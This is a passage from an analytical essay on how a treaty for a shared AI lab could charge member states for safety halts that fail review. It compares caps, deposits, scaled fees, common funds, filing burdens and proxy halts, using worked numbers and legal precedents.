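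Mongolia and Malta both have economies of roughly P's size, but Mongolia pays 0.004% and Malta 0.020%, because Mongolia is much poorer per head and more indebted. At those rates, their shares of the $900 million cost of a 30-day halt would be $36,000 and $180,000. The United States pays the maximum rate of 22%, so its share would be $198 million.

All of these sums are too low a charge for a failed halt. The UN scale divides a common bill, which the example lab's budget already does. P's ordinary share of the loss is $900,000, and R's is $450 million if it pays half the budget, as in the earlier examples. A drafter could copy the UN's way of measuring income but would need different rates.

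The limits are also political choices. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) has the same 22% ceiling as the UN but a minimum of 0.01%, ten times the UN's, according to its *Questions budgétaires* (2026). Because of the ceiling for least developed countries, Bangladesh pays half as much as Malta, though its economy is about twenty times the size. A country that leaves the list of least developed countries can face a sudden increase, so a lab that used such a list should phase in the higher charge.

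Income-based fines are a better model for the charge itself. Under Finland's *day-fine* system, which dates from 1921, the seriousness of the offense determines the number of day fines, and the offender's income determines the size of each one. Similarly, a member that halts the lab could owe 0.00015% of its GDP for each day the lab stands idle. R would then owe $30 million a day, or $900 million for the month, and P would owe $30,000 a day, or $900,000 for the month.

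The difficulty with day fines is measuring income. In 2002 Finnish police fined the Nokia executive Anssi Vanjoki €116,000 for speeding, based on his income in a year when he had sold stock options. He argued on appeal that his income had since fallen, and the court cut the fine by about 95%. England tried a similar system in 1992 and abandoned it within a year, after cases such as a £1,200 fine for a man who had dropped a crisp packet and hadn't declared his income. A country's income would be harder to hide, because national accounts are public. Averaging it over several years, as the UN does, also reduces the effect of an unusual year. But if a country grew quickly, perhaps because of AI, its charge would lag behind its income for years.

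### Caps and waivers

A cap limits what the loser pays, however large the actual loss is. The best-known example comes from the Aarhus Convention of 1998, under which most European countries have agreed that environmental lawsuits must not be "prohibitively expensive". Since 2013, courts in England and Wales have normally limited what a losing claimant owes the other side to £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organization. They also cap what a losing defendant owes, usually at £35,000.

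The rules followed years of argument over cases like Lilian Pallikaropoulos's challenge to a permit for a cement works in Rugby to burn tires. She lost in 2008, and the other side claimed £88,100 in costs. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that judges must consider both what the claimant can afford and whether the costs are objectively reasonable, given what is at stake for the environment. The UK Supreme Court then ordered her to pay £25,000. The second part of the test is useful for a lab, because even a charge that P could afford may be too high when the warning benefits everyone.

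The example lab could cap P's liability at the $8.1 million that gave it the right incentive in the earlier model. However, P could exploit the cap by halting repeatedly. Ten failed month-long halts would cost P about $90 million, including its budget share, and would cost the other members $8.9 billion. An annual cap would be worse than a cap for each halt, because after one failure the rest of the year's halts would incur no further charge. The treaty could raise the per-halt cap after a second failed halt within, say, two years, although this would sometimes penalize a member for bad luck.

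A waiver removes the whole charge. Britain's fee relief shows that a waiver requiring an application and a savings test may miss most of the people it is for. A published list of eligible states would be simpler. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), which administers disputes between states, has a fund for poorer states. According to the PCA's *Financial Assistance Fund*, a member state with a suitable agreement to settle disputes qualifies if it is on the OECD's list of aid recipients. With a list like this, P would know before a crisis whether it qualified. But a full waiver leaves P paying only its budget share, which is too little to discourage needless halts.

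### Deposits that come back

Romania has tried several versions of a refundable deposit for companies that challenge the award of public contracts. Business Review reported that the original plan required a deposit of 1% of the contract's value, which the state would keep if it rejected the challenge. The deposit took effect in 2014, with caps of about €25,000 for goods and services and €100,000 for construction. In January 2015 Romania's Constitutional Court struck down the rule that let the state keep the deposit, so companies still had to put up the money but always got it back.

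In *Star Storage* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed this weaker version. The Court considered that the deposit limited the right to go to court but did not undermine it, because the state could never keep the money. It also considered the limit proportionate, mainly because the deposit was capped at 1% of the contract's value, a modest sum for companies bidding on public contracts, and they could use a bank guarantee instead of cash. Raising the money, or paying a bank to guarantee it, would still make companies think before they complained.

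The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, had reached the opposite conclusion. She pointed out that Romania would have to return the money even to a company that had plainly abused the procedure. A company that wanted to harm a competitor might accept the cost, while one with a good case and little money might not be able to afford it. The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, in *ECJ deviates from AG Sharpston's opinion*, added that the Court couldn't treat the deposit as both harmless and a deterrent, because a deposit small enough to be harmless is too small to deter a rich company. He would prefer to fine companies after they abuse the procedure.

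For a shared lab, Sharpston was probably right. At the interest rates assumed earlier, an $8.1 million deposit certain to be returned after six months would cost P $243,000 and R about $20,000. It would burden P twelve times as much as R, and neither sum would matter to a government that expected to gain hundreds of millions from delay.

Complaints in Romania did fall. Romania Insider's *Romania's Complaints Council cancels public tenders worth EUR 846 mln* (2015) reported a drop of almost 35% in 2014, to 3,753. Business Review put the 2015 total at 2,559, the lowest since the complaints council opened, and the council upheld about 35% of its cases. This second fall came even though, for most of 2015, the state could no longer automatically keep a loser's deposit. The deposit may not explain the fall. Romania Insider's *More than half of the public tenders in Romania are challenged* (2016)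 reported that the number of contracts rose 21% in 2015 while their total value fell by about a third, so fewer of them may have been worth disputing.

Romania reintroduced a deposit in 2018. Mondaq's *Changes to provisions on public procurement disputes* describes a rate of 2%, and the law firm Gruia Dufaut lists caps from about €7,500 to €188,800, depending on the size of the contract.

*Star Storage* didn't test a deposit that the challenger loses only for abuse. Such a deposit would suit a lab better than either Romanian version, because a sincere member would expect to get its money back and a dishonest one might not. It would still be weak on its own, because if reviewers recognized 40% of pretexts, as in the earlier example, a dishonest government would expect to lose only $3.2 million of an $8.1 million deposit. The deposit could serve as a first payment toward a larger debt for bad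 faith, but P would still have to raise the money for the deposit.

### A common fund

The members could instead pay into a fund that covers the loss from any failed halt that was called in good faith. If they expected one failed month-long halt every five years, the fund would need $180 million a year. If each member contributed in proportion to its share of the budget, R would pay $90 million a year and P $180,000.

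If members pay into such a fund in the same proportions as they pay the budget, the result is the same as sharing each loss when it happens, except that they pay earlier. P again has almost no financial reason to avoid a needless halt. Making P pay the first $8.1 million would restore the incentive, but the arrangement would then amount to a capped bond. The fund's advantage is that the lab gets its money promptly and doesn't have to chase governments for it.

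Existing international funds are much smaller and have a different purpose. The UN report *Secretary-General's trust fund to assist States in the settlement of disputes* (2024) describes one, set up in 1989, that helps states pay for cases at the International Court of Justice. In February 2024 it awarded the Democratic Republic of the Congo about €755,000 for lawyers, research and other expenses in its case against Uganda. The fund held $3.2 million in June 2024, which would cover less than three hours of a halt at the example lab. It had received no contributions in that reporting period or the previous five.

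The equivalent fund for the law-of-the-sea tribunal held $13,684.95 in July 2025, according to the United Nations' *Status of voluntary trust funds administered by the Division for Ocean Affairs*. Because a fund that relies on donations can almost run out of money, a lab would need to make contributions compulsory. Compulsory contributions might still not be enough, since the UN General Assembly has to urge members to pay their compulsory dues on time.

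These funds can also be slow. The world court's fund awarded Benin $350,000 in May 2004 for a border dispute with Niger but didn't pay it until March 2024, once Benin had presented the required documents. The law-of-the-sea fund also requires an audited statement of account before it pays anything, as the United Nations' *ITLOS Trust Fund* explains. Audits prevent a government from inflating its expenses, but a member that must halt a lab within hours can't wait for one.

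A lab could still cover the same expenses as the funds. Helping P with engineers, lawyers and bank fees might cost about a million dollars per halt. This would help P bring a better case, but P would still pay the charge for a bad one. The lab could also lend P experts directly, which would be faster and harder to abuse than reimbursing invoices. The law-of-the-sea fund's rules provide for something similar, a list of professionals who have offered their help.

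### Making halts laborious instead of expensive

A treaty could also make members spend time and effort, for instance by requiring a detailed technical report with every halt. Economists call such a burden an *ordeal*. In 1982 Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser showed that a tedious application process can improve a welfare program, despite wasting everyone's time, if it discourages people who don't need the benefit more than it discourages those who do.

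An experiment in Indonesia partly supports them. Vivi Alatas and colleagues (2016) compared villages where officials automatically screened households for a cash benefit with villages where people had to apply in person. Recipients were substantially poorer in the villages where people had to apply, but making the application more burdensome didn't improve the targeting further. The researchers concluded that most of the effect came from better-off people not applying because they expected to fail the asset test.

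A filing requirement deters pretextual halts if governments expect reviewers to see through their reports. But if good engineers can make a report on a pretextual halt convincing, the requirement mostly deters governments without good engineers.

A study of American disability benefits shows how this can happen. When the government closed offices that helped people apply, the number of recipients nearby fell by 16% but applications fell by only 10%, so the people who gave up were more likely than average to have qualified (Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li, 2019). The effect was largest among people with little education or moderately severe conditions.

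Whether paperwork burdens a poor state more than a charge depends largely on when the paperwork is due. Suppose a full report takes 2,000 hours, about a year of one specialist's work. If P had four AI specialists, the report would take up a quarter of their working time in a year, compared with 0.25% for R's 400 specialists. P could hire consultants at $300 an hour for $600,000, much less than an $8.1 million charge. But it couldn't finish the report before halting a run that it thought was days from disaster, and the best-qualified people might already work for the lab.

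Countries claiming seabed beyond 200 nautical miles from their coasts have faced a similar problem. The law-of-the-sea convention gives them ten years to submit detailed technical data, and many poorer states couldn't meet that deadline. In 2008 the convention's members agreed that a state could meet it by submitting preliminary information and a plan for completing the full submission. The UN fund that helps developing states prepare these submissions held only $11,053.98 in July 2025.

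A lab could split its filing in the same way. A halt order might need only two pages naming the suspected hazard, the evidence and the work that has to stop. A fuller report could follow within two weeks, with help from the reviewing body's staff. The treaty could also require a minister to defend the halt in person within 48 hours. Ministers' time is scarce in rich and poor countries alike, so this would burden P and R more equally than money or paperwork would.

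### Five designs for the same halt

This comparison assumes that R pays half the lab's budget and that the reviewers don't uphold a 30-day halt but accept it as honest and careful. The bond design caps each member's charge at $8.1 million, while the scaled design sets it at 0.0045% of the member's GDP. The common fund covers every good-faith halt, and members contribute to it in proportion to their shares of the lab's budget. In every design, the members share any cost the charge doesn't cover, so the halting state pays part of that too.

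| Millions of dollars | P pays if P halts | Others absorb | R would pay if R halted | Others absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strict liability | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Capped bond | 9.0 | 891 | 454 | 446 |
| Scaled charge | 1.8 | 898 | 900 | 0 |
| Common fund | 0.9 | 899 | 450 | 450 |
| Payment only for abuse | 0.9 | 899 | 450 | 450 |

When P halts, R bears about half of what the others absorb in every design except full strict liability. Small differences in what P pays therefore barely affect the other members but strongly affect P's decision. In the earlier model, where a justified halt avoids $90 billion of harm, the group should halt once the odds of danger reach 1 to 100. P would wait for even odds under full strict liability, but would halt at 1 to 100 under the capped bond, 1 to 500 under the scaled charge, and 1 to 1,000 under the last two designs.

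The capped bond looks best on those figures, but they were calculated as if a dollar matters as much to P as to everyone else. That may be roughly true if P is more like Malta, but if it is more like Mongolia, the scaled charge or the fund may come closer to charging P the right amount, because the earlier analysis found that P should face no further charge if a dollar matters ten times as much to it.

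Charging only for abuse is riskier for P than the table shows. If reviewers wrongly accuse an honest government 5% of the time, and the penalty is the full loss, P's expected payment rises by $45 million, five times its total payment under the capped bond. A common fund that doesn't cover bad faith carries the same risk. Either design would need a high standard of proof or a separate limit on what P could owe.

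The scaled charge is no cheaper for R than full strict liability. Under either rule, if R received 40% of the benefit, it would wait for odds of 1 to 40 before halting, which is later than the group would like. Under the other three designs, R would halt at odds close to 1 to 80.

Now suppose that R halts the lab on a pretext. R already bears $450 million of the loss through the budget, so the $200 million gain in the earlier examples wouldn't tempt it. Suppose instead that the delay is worth $600 million to R. As before, the reviewers reject the halt 90% of the time and recognize the pretext 40% of the time. If they uphold the halt, the members share the loss.

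| Millions of dollars | R pays if the pretext is recognized | R pays if the halt is rejected but the pretext missed | R expects to pay | Others expect to absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strict liability | 900 | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Capped bond | 454 | 454 | 454 | 446 |
| Scaled charge | 900 | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Common fund | 900 | 450 | 630 | 270 |
| Payment only for abuse | 900 | 450 | 630 | 270 |

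Only the capped bond fails to deter R, which would gain about $146 million by halting. Removing the cap when reviewers find bad faith would raise R's expected payment to about $632 million and make the halt unprofitable. But this and the last two designs deter R only by a small margin. If the reviewers recognized only 30% of pretexts, R would expect to pay about $585 million under the fund or the abuse rule and would go ahead with the halt.

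### Halts by proxy

If a halt costs P much less than it costs R, R has a reason to act through P. Suppose the treaty removes the cap on R's charge when reviewers find bad faith, but limits P's charge to $8.1 million whatever they find. If P halts at R's request, R bears about $446 million through the budget and could cover P's expected costs for about $8 million more. R would then spend about $455 million on a delay worth $600 million to it, whereas it would lose money by calling the same halt itself.

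Removing P's cap for bad faith would help only a little, because P couldn't realistically pay $900 million and might not be acting in bad faith. R could give P selected alarming intelligence and let P reach its own conclusion, in which case P's halt would be sincere.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) has dealt with a similar loophole. Companies that want to mine the international seabed need a state to sponsor them. Nauru, a Pacific island nation that hoped to sponsor one, worried that it might be liable for more damage than it could afford, which led to a request for the tribunal's advice. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (ITLOS, 2011) advised that rich and poor sponsors face the same liability rules, because otherwise companies from rich countries could set up in poor ones to escape strict regulation, creating sponsoring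 states "of convenience".

But the tribunal also ruled out strict liability for sponsors, which owe compensation only if they fail to take proper care. It accepted that some precautions could be less demanding for a state with less scientific and technical capability. Similarly, a lab could accept a less sophisticated safety case from P but still require it to be honest. This would protect P from the largest bills and give R less to gain by using P's name.

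Litigants have also been accused of using a poorer person to keep costs down. David Edwards, who qualified for legal aid, started the Rugby cement case. His opponents argued that other residents had put him forward for that reason, but in 2004 the judge let the claim continue. Edwards lived in the town and had a real interest in its air, whoever had encouraged him to sue. P would likewise have a real interest in preventing a disaster, so evidence that R had encouraged P to halt wouldn't show that the danger was invented.

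Disclosure is the mildest remedy. P would have to declare who had paid for its experts, lawyers and security, and whether anyone had offered it anything for the halt. English judges already require claimants in Aarhus cases to disclose outside funding and can take it into account when they set the cap. Since 2022, the World Bank's investment arbitration center has also required parties to name outside funders. An honest member could comply easily, and open support can be proper, as it was when other Muslim-majority countries helped The Gambia. But disclosure is less useful against threats. If R hinted that it might cut P's aid, P would have no payment or offer to declare and would probably be afraid to mention the hint.

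Joint liability would go further and make R pay if the reviewers found it had arranged the halt. The law-of-the-sea convention makes states that act together jointly and severally liable for damage caused by their failure to meet their seabed responsibilities, so a claimant can demand the full amount from any of them. Copying this rule exactly could be disastrous for P, because the lab might pursue P for the whole $900 million if R refused to pay. It would be safer to charge R for whatever the others lost and keep P's cap unless P had knowingly concealed the arrangement.

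If R had to pay the full $900 million when caught, the proxy halt would stop being worthwhile once R expected about a one-in-three chance of being caught. Charging R twice the loss would lower that threshold to about 11%. The treaty should exempt any support that both states have declared, so that R can still lend P engineers or guarantee its bond without taking on the entire debt.

Neither remedy works as well when the sponsor is a company or a country outside the lab. Only governments can bring complaints at the World Trade Organization, so when Australia required plain packaging for cigarettes, the tobacco industry supported and lobbied governments to challenge it, according to Pursuit's *Big Tobacco vs Australia's plain packaging*. Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras, Indonesia and Ukraine brought complaints. Tobacco Tactics' *Australia* cites claims that Philip Morris covered some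 of the legal costs of the Dominican Republic and Cuba, and British American Tobacco those of Ukraine and Honduras. *Corporate power and the international trade regime preventing progressive policy action*, a review of research on trade and health, describes a wider pattern of tobacco companies turning to economically vulnerable countries to act for them.

The challenge ended in June 2020, when the WTO's Appellate Body dismissed the last appeals, as *Public health round-up* reported. By then the dispute had lasted eight years, and New Zealand had delayed its own packaging law for part of that time while it waited for the outcome. An AI company that wanted to delay a shared lab by a month could benefit in the same way from a halt that failed. The lab's treaty can't bind the company directly, but each member could pass a law requiring firms in its territory to disclose payments connected with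 a halt, and to repay the lab if they hid any.
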